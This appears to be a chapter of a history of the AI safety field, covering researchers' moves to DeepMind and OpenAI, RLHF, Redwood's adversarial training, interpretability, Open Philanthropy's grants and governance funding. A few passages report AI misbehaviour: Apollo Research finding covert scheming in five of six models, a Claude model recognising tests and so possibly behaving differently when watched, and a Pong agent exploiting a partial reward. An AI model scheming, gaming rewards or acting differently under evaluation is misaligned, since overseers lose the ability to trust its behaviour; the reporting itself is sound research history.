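According to AI Impacts, several key researchers left MIRI, FHI and FLI for DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016. Jan Leike, who had held a research post at FHI, joined DeepMind that year, as did Victoria Krakovna, who had coordinated FLI's volunteers. Christiano, who had worked with MIRI, joined OpenAI soon afterwards.

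Such moves are one reason why spending overstates the field's early growth. Suppose four researchers each cost a charity $100,000 a year (an invented figure), and all four go to a company where they cost $300,000:

before: 4 × $100,000 = $400,000

after: 4 × $300,000 = $1,200,000

Measured spending rises by $800,000, about a quarter of the field's recorded growth in 2016, but the same four people are doing the work. The field gains people only if the charity uses the $400,000 it saved to hire replacements, who may take years to become as useful as those who left.

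The extra spending might still have brought some benefit. AI Impacts acknowledged that a researcher could conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind as elsewhere. She would work with skilled engineers and with colleagues who might use her results in the systems they were building. But she would also depend on her employer's plans, and as of early 2017, no company had publicly committed to expanding its safety team.

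### Learning from human feedback

The new company teams soon produced an important result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried to teach a system a task that people could recognise but not easily define. All six researchers, including Amodei and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, worked at OpenAI or DeepMind.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores the system's behaviour, and the system learns to raise its score. A badly written function can reward the wrong thing. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A second neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to every moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to two clips, then

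probability that a person prefers the first = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips of the system's behaviour had equal total predicted rewards, each had a 50% probability of being the one a person would prefer. If one clip's total was a point higher, its probability was 73%. The system practised whatever earned the highest predicted reward, and the predictor improved as people compared new clips. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

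On eight simulated robot tasks, a system trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward function. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. The human-trained system did better than ordinary training in the driving game Enduro, but never learned to pass the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone having to write a reward function for a backflip.

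The experiments also produced a small example of the danger that worried safety researchers. In one test, the researchers replaced the human judges with a program that chose whichever clip earned more reward in the game, and collected all its feedback at the start of training. In Pong, the predictor sometimes captured only part of the true reward. The system optimised that part, learning to avoid losing points but not to score, and so kept the ball in play in extremely long volleys.

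A typical Atari run took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor and cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took around five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. A full run therefore cost about $61, while a day of a $300,000 researcher's time cost more than $1,100. A university could have afforded hundreds of runs, so compute can't explain why companies did this project. The companies had already hired people who were good at this kind of training, and gave them time to apply it to safety.

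Academic researchers had been training systems from human ratings and comparisons for years, and Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of a framework from Berkeley. In that framework, a robot and a person play a game in which both want to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. The company researchers made learning from people work with modern neural networks.

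### Why companies adopted it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned out to solve a commercial problem. A language model trained only to predict text may answer a question with more questions or with something offensive. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained to follow instructions, partly with RLHF, to those from the original GPT-3, even when the new model was more than a hundred times smaller. RLHF then became a key part of training ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

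When a safety method improves a product, the company can fund it from the product's budget. It pays for the human judgements, lends its best engineers and tests the method on its largest models. In the 2026 dataset on the field's history, the number of papers matching a search for RLHF and related methods rises from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. These totals are rough because they come from keyword searches, and the early ones are low partly because the vocabulary was new. Most of this work is more about making AI systems useful than about preventing a catastrophe.

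Companies had little commercial reason to fund other kinds of safety research. MIRI's mathematics gave them nothing to sell, and it stayed mostly at MIRI. Some experimental questions were also commercially unattractive. A chatbot that gives an offensive answer once in 10,000 conversations may be good enough to sell, so its maker has little reason to spend heavily on reducing the rate to one in a billion. For a system that could cause a disaster, a similar reduction in failures might determine whether it is safe enough to use.

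### Experiments outside the companies

Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in Berkeley in 2021, chose this problem for its first large project. Its researchers wanted a language model that would continue a story without ever describing an injury. Such descriptions were a harmless stand-in for a failure that must never happen. The researchers trained a second model to reject violent continuations and paid people to find examples that it wrongly accepted. They then trained it on these mistakes and repeated the search, a technique called adversarial training.

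The time people needed to find a new mistake roughly doubled, from 20 minutes to 44 without a software tool and from 13 to 26 with one. But Redwood later judged that the project had fallen well short of its goal. One participant in a later debate about RLHF saw Redwood's pursuit of extremely low error rates as work that people trying to make AI more capable might not attempt.

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, which shows that a charity could run experiments on language models if a donor was willing to pay. But Redwood couldn't train a leading model of its own or look inside one that belonged to a company.

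Universities were the other alternative. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, set out the foundation's plan to build an academic field. Dewey thought that machine learning departments already contained people with the right skills. But professors needed interested students, students needed supervisors, and both needed workshops where they could discuss the problems, so all three had to come at once. Open Philanthropy made large grants to Russell's centre at Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, and planned a fellowship for doctoral students.

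Dewey spent a lot of time talking to each professor because the foundation's interests were unusual and hard to explain. He expected the doctoral students to produce many of the best ideas because they would have had time to explore different approaches early in their careers. But those students could take company jobs after graduating, and AI Impacts was already urging the community to help the new centres recruit and keep good people. The centres therefore added researchers to the field but did not necessarily keep experiments in universities.

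### Anthropic and the study of what happens inside models

In 2021, Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic, which combined safety research with the development of leading models. Anthropic has argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. This argument rests partly on the scarcity of such models, but it matters only to people who expect experiments on them to help.

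A company could also raise far more than a charity. Anthropic's first funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, brought in $124 million, one and a half times what Open Philanthropy gave to all its AI grantees that year. In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from the FTX group. By comparison, the FTX Future Fund awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects. People who cared about AI risk could provide much more money when they expected a stake in a valuable company in return.

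Anthropic's founders included Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher. He had led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of an image-recognition network. In work published in 2020, the team found groups of artificial neurons that responded to windows, wheels and car bodies, and traced how the network combined them to detect a car. Researchers hoped similar methods might eventually reveal whether an AI was deceiving its operators, which might be impossible to tell from its answers alone.

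Some of this work needed little compute. In 2021 Anthropic's team studied language models with only one or two layers, small enough for a university to train. In 2024 the researchers examined a commercial model, Claude. They found a pattern inside one version that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, Claude brought the bridge into almost every conversation. Outsiders could have invented the same method, but they would have needed Anthropic's permission to apply it to Claude.

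The 2026 dataset lists only about $1.04 million in grants for interpretability, 0.15% of the grant money it assigns to a subject. Its compiler calculated that interpretability had 37 times as many papers as this funding would predict, given the field's average. But the dataset counts only grants, so it leaves out what companies spend on their own staff. Ten interpretability researchers at $300,000 each would cost a company $3 million a year, about three times the recorded total. The dataset can also miss interpretability work paid for by a general grant to an organisation. The 37-fold gap is therefore weak evidence of how much money the subject had, but the small grant total does suggest that a researcher who wanted to study it outside a company had few dedicated grants to apply for.

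OpenAI and Anthropic also employed people to work on interpretability years before it had an obvious commercial use, apparently because their leaders thought it important. Investors later saw a market and put $50 million into Goodfire, a start-up that makes interpretability tools. Commercial value made it much easier to get computers and staff, but it was not essential where the people in charge already cared about safety.

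### Did the move speed up AI?

Supporters of working in companies argued that nobody else had the models, and that a method invented elsewhere might never reach the people building dangerous systems. Critics argued that safety researchers were helping those companies succeed. Many in the community thought faster progress in AI left less time to make it safe, so a useful safety technique could do harm if it also made AI more powerful or profitable.

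Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the hardest example. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his reasons for working on it from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI involved human judgement, so researchers had to learn how to train systems with it. He also thought research was worthwhile only if it addressed real alignment problems, and he did not count all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

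Readers disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to the AI boom. One critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* called ChatGPT by far the most successful AI product to date, and thought it could plausibly have led to $10 billion of additional investment. Someone in the same discussion guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so the additional $10 billion would have been 2% to 5% of it. Even this overstates the effect of RLHF if ChatGPT succeeded mainly because its underlying model was much stronger than those of earlier chatbots.

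Christiano's defenders replied that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became profitable. The team behind ChatGPT specialised in reinforcement learning, they said, and would probably have tried RLHF or something equally good. This is persuasive about the long run, since companies had a strong reason to make their models useful, but even a short delay might have mattered to people who thought they were running out of time. The defence also weakens the case for the original work, because it implies that safety researchers gained only a head start by developing RLHF first.

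Campos and Schiff report that the community is similarly divided about OpenAI and Anthropic. Some members consider these companies much more careful than their rivals, while others blame them for accelerating the race. To settle the question, an outsider would have to judge the quality of a company's safety research, its culture and its leaders' true intentions. The company's employees are best placed to judge these things, but they also have the most to lose by criticising it.

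### The OpenAI grant as a test case

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was an early bet that the community should work with companies. OpenAI had approached the foundation about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed a broader partnership. Open Philanthropy thought that leading AI research companies would probably be essential to creating a setting where people could do technical safety research effectively. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fit its description of such a company. The foundation also hoped that a close relationship would make safety work more respectable and improve the careers of people who wanted to do it.

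Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. As a board member, he expected to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The foundation thought this influence would be especially valuable if transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) arrived within 20 years.

Benjamin Hoffman, a blogger, objected to the grant within weeks. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that if anything could still be done about superintelligent AI, OpenAI was adding to the danger. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he thought that the main thing OpenAI received for the seat was the foundation's endorsement. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, so the $30 million grant was only 3% of its expected funds. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it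 must have wanted the approval of the main donor to AI safety, which would encourage others to see it as a safety organisation. If it did need the money, he thought the grant was helping a dangerous project grow.

Commenters on Hoffman's post replied that OpenAI had little need for an endorsement because it already had famous founders and could hire whomever it wanted. One also pointed out that pledges are not cash. OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations, which makes Open Philanthropy's share about 23% rather than 3%. This makes Hoffman's worry about endorsement less convincing and his worry about growth more convincing.

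Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, defended it by arguing that OpenAI was effectively certain to start without it. In his view, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so created its for-profit company and raised new funds before 2019. Its other donors might also have given more. He hoped the foundation's involvement had slowed AI progress, and doubted that it had sped it up.

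One critic answered that frontier research depends partly on luck. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough in n draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If OpenAI had $100 million from other sources, another $30 million would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it had $1 billion, the same $30 million would make almost no difference. Moskovitz rejected the analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and had seen investors fund companies on the strength of a good story and progress short of a breakthrough.

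His defence is plausible as far as the money goes, because OpenAI had wealthy backers who could probably have replaced the $30 million. But that doesn't show that the grant achieved its purpose, which was influence. Moskovitz said he was unsure how much he could legally share, but that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to think about them. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky accepted that faster progress was bad, other things equal, but said OpenAI had also done good things and set some important precedents.

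Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. One critic of how the community handled its partnership with OpenAI thought the original deal might have been reasonable, and that the mistake was failing to protect the board seat. People from the early community still have some formal influence at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

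### Access to models since 2024

Outside researchers can now do much more with leading models than they could in 2020. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an independent evaluation group, tested six of them for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal their operators did not intend, and found it in five. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of the newest systems, and in April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network.

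Researchers can also study the internals of some models without joining a company. In July 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of interpretability tools for its openly available Gemma models. A university group can use these tools without paying to train the models or the tools, but its findings may not hold for the most capable private systems.

Changing or inspecting those systems still usually requires a company's cooperation. Apollo worked with OpenAI in 2025 on training that reduced hidden misbehaviour about 30-fold but did not eliminate it. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic's researchers translated the model's internal activity into readable text and found that it recognised it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real-world use. An outsider who read only the answers could have wrongly assumed that the model would behave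 as well in general as it did during a test.

Company researchers can run short of compute too. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work on controlling future superhuman AI, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. One observer noted that the compute used to train leading models had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, the promised amount would be only about 0.06% of its 2027 compute (20% ÷ 4.2⁴). Leike, by then the team's co-leader, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

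## Why did policy and other problems get so little work?

Policy got little work before 2023 mainly because the donors who could have funded more did not know which policies would reduce the danger, and feared that early regulation would do harm. Few people understood both advanced AI and government, but a large enough grant could attract some of them. Money was also less scarce than a recent series of yearly governance grants suggests, because the series appears to leave out all of the nearly $102 million that Open Philanthropy awarded to one policy centre in Washington between 2019 and 2021.

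Non-technical work was once a larger part of the field. In 2014 FHI, which mostly studied long-run strategy, accounted for nearly half of the spending, and MIRI's mathematics accounted for the rest. In 2016 total spending doubled, but strategy budgets grew by only about 20%, according to AI Impacts. At those rates, strategy's share of the total would have fallen by about two fifths in a year (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6).

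AI Impacts thought policy and other non-technical problems probably got so little work because the route into them was harder to specify and improve. A student who wanted to do technical research could take a doctorate in machine learning and pick a problem from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but no degree prepared anyone to advise a government about AI systems that did not exist yet. AI Impacts suggested that the community might set up a master's or doctoral course to fill this gap. It worried that without one, policymakers would lack guidance on long-run strategy, and safety researchers would lose touch with each other and with the rest of AI.

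These figures leave out people who worked on near-term AI policy for other reasons. Many were entering the field by 2017 but had not yet produced much.

### The first governance groups

AI governance is research and practical work on the policies, institutions and agreements that determine how people build and use AI. At the start of 2017, FHI and its joint centre with Cambridge were the only large group studying AI strategy. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, was also long established but much smaller. A team at Yale studied the global politics of AI, mostly for little or no pay.

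Open Philanthropy funded the work of Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who led the Yale team, in 2017 and again in 2018 at Oxford, where his group became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). So some people had been willing to start on the subject before a donor would fund them properly.

In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in late 2020, Luke Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that the foundation had made at least partly to improve AI governance. He guessed that 22 of them went almost entirely to that purpose. Of those 22, one dates from 2016, three each from 2017 and 2018, one from 2019 and 14 from 2020. Many of the recipients were established institutions outside the AI safety community, such as the Wilson Center and the RAND Corporation.

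### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The single grant from 2019, much larger than the others, gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that the foundation thought American security officials often cared too much about staying ahead of other countries in technology. A lead over China would not prevent accidents, and pursuing one could make them more likely. The foundation wanted officials to have advisers who understood this.

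CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. His founding team included a former CIA specialist in Chinese technology, a former Pentagon planner and a former chief judge of the military appeals court. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy, but most of her colleagues had built their careers in government or universities. The grant shows that money could bring experienced people into AI policy from outside the community, without having to train them for years first.

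CSET also depended heavily on Matheny. Open Philanthropy believed that he combined knowledge of AI, concern about its risks and experience of government to a unique degree, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET after he left. When it made its third grant in 2021, Dewey Murdick, a member of the founding team, was in charge. As director, Murdick said the original funding had been "basically a risk".

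By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. The September 2022 list of people in the field included only ten of them, because few of CSET's staff worked on catastrophic risk. Whether policy was thinly staffed therefore depends partly on whether you count people who worked on it for other reasons. If a report on computer chips helps a government handle a dangerous AI, it is useful even if its author has never worried about extinction. Open Philanthropy said it would fund useful work whether or not the people doing it shared its concerns.

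### Why uncertainty made money hard to use

The foundation believed that policy could matter. Muehlhauser's example was the Nunn–Lugar Act. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations funded a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed two senators, who introduced the act to pay for securing and dismantling the arsenal. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

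For AI, nobody could say with much confidence what the equivalent law should contain. From about 2015, the foundation had struggled to find governance grants that promised a high return. One difficulty was that few specialists in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI. Muehlhauser found this understandable because the subject was speculative and most institutions do not plan that far ahead.

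The other difficulty was that a policy could succeed and still make things worse. Stricter rules in America and Europe might prevent an accident, or they might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI progress might make countries richer and more cooperative, or it might leave less time to prepare. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", because it was unclear whether the effect would be positive or negative. He encountered it more often in governance than in grants to machine learning researchers.

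He showed how much it matters with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. The safer one has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit

The riskier grant has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing equally large harm:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit

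The riskier grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit of benefit costs twice as much. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the expected benefit would be zero. Spending ten times as much would not help, because it would increase the possible harm as much as the possible good.

The same arithmetic explains why the foundation paid for research before advocacy. If a study could reveal in advance whether the riskier grant would do harm, the donor would withhold the money in the bad case, and the expected benefit would return to 40 units. The study would add 20 units, as much as the grant was worth without it. No study of AI policy could be so reliable, but even a partial answer would have been valuable.

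Open Philanthropy therefore funded research on how AI might develop and on which "intermediate goals" to pursue. These were nearer aims, such as a particular regulation, that would make a good outcome more likely. It also paid for scholarships, career advice and training for officials, and backed a few causes it had come to trust, such as better methods for verifying that advanced systems are safe. But in 2020 it had no firm list of goals because its views were still changing quickly.

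Two years later, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck for the field. The survey went to 229 people whom its organisers considered knowledgeable in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and 107 replied with their views on funding 53 possible goals. The field had dozens of concrete proposals by then, but specialists had not settled which of them deserved funding.

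### The governance grants that went missing

*A genealogy of AI safety*, the 2026 dataset on the field's history, shows recorded governance grants rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. This series can't include CSET, because its total for 2021 is $3.6 million, and Open Philanthropy gave the centre $8 million in January and $38.9 million in August of that year. The dataset mentions CSET's original $55 million grant separately and gives no figure for 2019, the year of that award.

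The three CSET grants add up to $101.9 million, about three times the series' five-year total of $34.2 million. CSET expected its funding to last from 2019 to 2025, so a rough correction is to spread it evenly over those seven years, which gives about $14.6 million a year.

| Year | Governance grants in the series | CSET grants, by year of award | Series plus an even share of the CSET money |
|---|---|---|---|
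| 2018 | $0.4 million | – | $0.4 million |
| 2019 | not given | $55.0 million | at least $14.6 million |
| 2020 | $1.5 million | – | $16.1 million |
| 2021 | $3.6 million | $46.9 million | $18.2 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 million | – | $24.9 million |
| 2023 | $18.4 million | – | $33.0 million |

In the corrected figures, governance funding jumped in 2019 and then about doubled between 2020 and 2023, whereas the original series shows a twelvefold rise over those three years. The corrected total for 2023 is also higher than the $24.6 million that the dataset gives for technical safety.

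The dataset lists the $81.7 million Open Philanthropy granted in 2021, its largest annual total before the public turn, as investment in technical safety. But the foundation filed both of that year's grants to CSET, a policy centre, under AI risk. If the $81.7 million covers everything under that heading, as seems likely, CSET received 57% of it.

Other grants are hard to classify. Muehlhauser guessed that 35% to 90% of the $30 million for OpenAI, or $10.5 million to $27 million, supported governance, presumably because the foundation wanted influence over the company's decisions. The series starts too late to include that grant. The 46-fold rise is therefore a poor guide to how neglected policy was. It describes the growth of smaller grants, which is still useful because a new group with an unusual idea was more likely to depend on one of those than on another $55 million grant.

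### Misuse and interactions between systems

In 2016 Karnofsky named misuse and accidents as the two kinds of AI risk with the highest stakes. He feared that an authoritarian government or a terrorist group might use AI to develop another enormously powerful technology. He wanted institutions with policy expertise to work out how governments, companies and researchers should respond, perhaps starting with surveillance and drones. At the time, his foundation had only begun to discuss which kinds of misuse to worry about.

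Karnofsky thought that people paid to study misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible, which could provoke bad regulation. Technical research on accidents carried less of this risk, and he thought it could help with misuse indirectly. If accidents proved easy to prevent, the field could turn to misuse, and if they proved hard to prevent, the technical work would be extremely valuable. A donor who was unsure therefore had a reason to begin with the technical work. But policy institutions take years to build, so a field that waits for the technical answer may be unprepared when misuse becomes possible.

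Harm can also come from several AI systems that each work as their owners intend. Most technical research was about one machine and its operators, like the office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems*. Muehlhauser mentioned one unlikely way for even limited AI to cause a catastrophe, in which America and Russia both automate parts of their nuclear command. Each country could test its own system thoroughly and still miss a danger that arises only when the two systems react to each other.

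Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, called such dangers "emergent effects" because they belong to a whole system rather than to any one part, and gave the First World War as a historical example. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about his report, and cited arms races and pressure to strike first as reasons for its CSET grant. The problem received some attention from security experts, but comparatively little as a technical subject. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists no organisation specialising in aligning many AI agents until its last period, which begins in 2024, when Softmax appears among the newcomers. The dataset covers recent years in much more detail than earlier ones, so it may have missed older groups.

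### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do something harmful, such as help an attacker break into a computer network, whatever its makers intended. The field had no organisation dedicated to such tests until 2022, when Beth Barnes started ARC Evals within Christiano's Alignment Research Center. ARC Evals is now an independent organisation called METR. Apollo Research followed in 2023. In the same year, outsiders tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release.

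Part of the delay, like the early shortage of experiments, came from having little to test. In 2016, no AI system could have planned a cyberattack. This explains the delay before 2020 better than the delay over the next two years, because outsiders could test GPT-3's behaviour from 2020. It probably had few dangerous abilities, but they could have used it to develop methods for later models.

The dataset records no grants specifically for evaluations before 2024, and about $96.7 million since. The lack of earlier grants partly reflects how the dataset classifies them, since a general grant to the Alignment Research Center could have paid for ARC Evals without being listed as an evaluations grant. About $76 million of the later total comes from the Canadian, Australian, American and European governments, and the Canadian and Australian sums are budgets for several years. The total also leaves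 out Britain's $159 million for its AI institute, which the dataset classes as field-building although testing models is a large part of the institute's work.

These amounts still show how quickly a neglected subject could grow once governments wanted the work done. Philanthropists had funded the first testers, but a ministry that had to decide whether a new model was dangerous needed test results itself and could pay for them with public money.

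### Were people, beliefs or funders' tastes to blame?

A lack of qualified people slowed policy work, as the 2018 survey of effective altruist organisations suggests. But CSET hired experienced officials within months of its first grant, and many of Open Philanthropy's smaller grants went to specialists already working at other think tanks. The most serious shortage was of people who understood government and had also thought carefully about far more powerful AI. Such people might have worked out which policies to support.

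The belief that regulation was premature more clearly affected the kind of work donors supported. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that regulating AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because existing systems did considerable good and posed few risks, and strict rules might drive research underground or abroad. He still wanted more policy research, and was interested in institutions that could judge whether and when governments should act, even if they only argued against acting for the foreseeable future.

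The foundation repeated the worry in 2019, when it feared that CSET might bring on premature regulation by drawing attention to AI. It believed CSET shared its caution, which reassured it, and it gave CSET a $55 million grant. But the worry made an adviser to officials a better candidate for funding than a group campaigning for new laws, and such a group would have had few other large donors to approach.

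Campos and Schiff argue that the community framed AI risk early on as a set of technical problems for researchers to solve, although it understood that the danger could affect everyone. The climate and animal welfare movements, by contrast, presented their causes as social problems from the start. If progress depends on advanced computer science, lawyers and campaigners seem to have little to offer, so the field has less reason to recruit them. Campos and Schiff also think that close ties to AI companies may have made it harder for the community's main organisations to fund work the companies would consider hostile.

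Some insiders later agreed that policy had been neglected. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR AI, a research organisation (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024). When he asked what big mistakes the community had made, three said it had underestimated public outreach and policy, while nine criticised its reliance on theoretical arguments and eight criticised its insularity.

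McLean did not raise every subject in every interview, so each number is a minimum. Some of the other 14 people may also have thought policy had received too little work. He chose people partly because he could easily reach them, and nobody from MIRI was available. The reasons people gave are therefore more useful than the counts.

Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments among rationalists, a lack of faith that people could solve coordination problems, and a dislike of consensus views. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that people had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was work they already enjoyed. Her suspicion is hard to test, because someone who loves mathematics and someone who thinks it essential may behave the same way for years. MIRI's leaders later put communications and policy ahead of the research they had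 long pursued, which is some evidence against her view.

### What changed after 2022

Policy work expanded too quickly for a shortage of trained people to have been the main obstacle. Recorded grants, excluding CSET, rose by 79% in 2023, and over the next few years the number of non-technical staff grew faster than the number of technical researchers, even allowing for a wider definition of the field. Some of the new staff had probably entered through the fellowships and research groups that donors had supported since 2017, so earlier spending on training partly explains the growth. Others came from organisations that had already been working on AI policy for different reasons.

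Funders' tastes probably didn't change that fast either. Open Philanthropy was still the largest donor, and it was rapidly expanding its policy grants. But governments were now about to act with or without its advice, so a donor could no longer avoid premature regulation by staying out of the debate. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop common thresholds for severe risks. The EU's AI Act came into force that August. A month later, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models.

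This fits the explanation from belief best, though the timing doesn't match perfectly. Recorded governance grants nearly tripled in 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until November 30. At least some of that growth must have had other causes, such as more capable models, more people to fund or more staff time to assess them.

People were still unsure which policies would help after the shortage of money had ended. Ben Cottier, one of McLean's interviewees, supported work on governance but warned that regulation could slow down careful countries and let reckless ones take the lead. Muehlhauser had raised much the same doubt in 2020. Three other interviewees thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake, while one was in favour. Donors paid for much more policy work anyway, because it had become riskier to wait for a clear answer than to act.

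## Why did the community not seek public attention sooner?

The AI safety community avoided public attention mainly because its leading figures expected publicity to bring misleading news stories, premature laws and hostility from the AI researchers they hoped to recruit. A shortage of staff would have kept any public campaign small, but hardly anyone in the community tried to run one before 2023. The caution was easier to defend in 2016, when few people found AI's abilities frightening, than in 2022.

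### Too few people or too much caution?

In early 2017, AI Impacts found little work focused on outreach. It attributed this largely to caution, because organisations wanted to avoid messages that might frame the issues badly. By contrast, it attributed the slow growth of non-technical work to a lack of people, because the route into that work was unclear. It suggested that someone might fill the outreach gap in the next year or two.

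Staff time would still have been a problem. A field of about 50 people had nobody to spare for a press office, and talking to journalists took time away from research. Cotton-Barratt writes in *How valuable is movement growth?* that anyone who has found a good way to help the world faces a similar trade-off between doing the work and persuading others to join in. He thought that in a promising area without a track record, showing that useful work is possible may be one of the best ways to attract people. By that argument, a small field should do research first, even if it has nothing to fear from the press.

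But the community did spend time on persuasion. In 2018 MIRI estimated that outreach, influence and field-building made up a large majority of the research activity motivated by concern about advanced AI. MIRI was counting researchers who chose technical problems partly to draw others into the field, which is why its estimate seems to contradict AI Impacts. MIRI later described most of its own past outreach as aimed at people who might do technical work. So a shortage of staff can't fully explain the lack of public outreach, because the community had some time for outreach and chose to spend it on possible colleagues.

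### The publicity of 2014 and 2015

By then the community had already had one brief period of public attention. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and in August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Newspapers around the world repeated the warnings.

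Money and recruits followed. Musk pledged his $10 million in January 2015, nearly 300 applicants competed for it, and by 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. According to AI Impacts, the field's rapid growth began with the publication of *Superintelligence*.

Mass publicity was only partly responsible. The largest gift came from a rich donor who admired a long and difficult book, and FLI had brought AI researchers together at a conference in Puerto Rico before it announced the grants. A book or a conference can set out an argument in full, which a headline can't. The episode is therefore stronger evidence for the value of persuading a few influential people than for the value of persuading the public.

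Some of the response was scornful. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to people who warned of an AI apocalypse.

The scorn does not seem to have spread to most researchers. Of the 25 whom Karnofsky and his staff interviewed in 2016, those with a view were generally supportive, even though his staff had sought out sceptics. Researchers may be polite to a foundation with money to give away. Still, a year and a half of alarming headlines had not alienated the people whose help the field most wanted.

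### Karnofsky's case for caution

Karnofsky nevertheless thought that the coverage had done damage. His argument had three steps, and each depended on an assumption about how other people would behave:

1. **Publicity leads to distorted coverage.** This assumes that journalists cannot easily convey a risk that is small today but might become catastrophic within decades. Karnofsky believed that efforts to raise the subject's profile had already contributed to inaccurate stories.
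2. **Distorted coverage invites premature regulation.** This assumes that frightened politicians act quickly, and that their rules would do more harm than good. By 2016 he considered such regulation "a live risk".
3. **The threat of regulation turns AI researchers against the subject.** This assumes that researchers would blame whoever had raised the alarm. Karnofsky thought that merely being seen to raise it might be enough.

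The third step mattered most to a field with only a dozen or so full-time technical researchers. Losing the goodwill of thousands of possible colleagues would have hurt the field more than sympathy from newspaper readers, who couldn't do the research, could have helped it.

Karnofsky also had reason to think seeking public attention could wait. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, so it might well be much further away. He also expected that if it came close, many people would become intensely aware of its risks without the community's help. On those assumptions, early publicity had drawbacks and brought little benefit. But people need time to act on what they notice, and Karnofsky himself warned that society would find it harder to prepare if AI improved rapidly and unexpectedly.

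### Spreading ideas slowly and accurately

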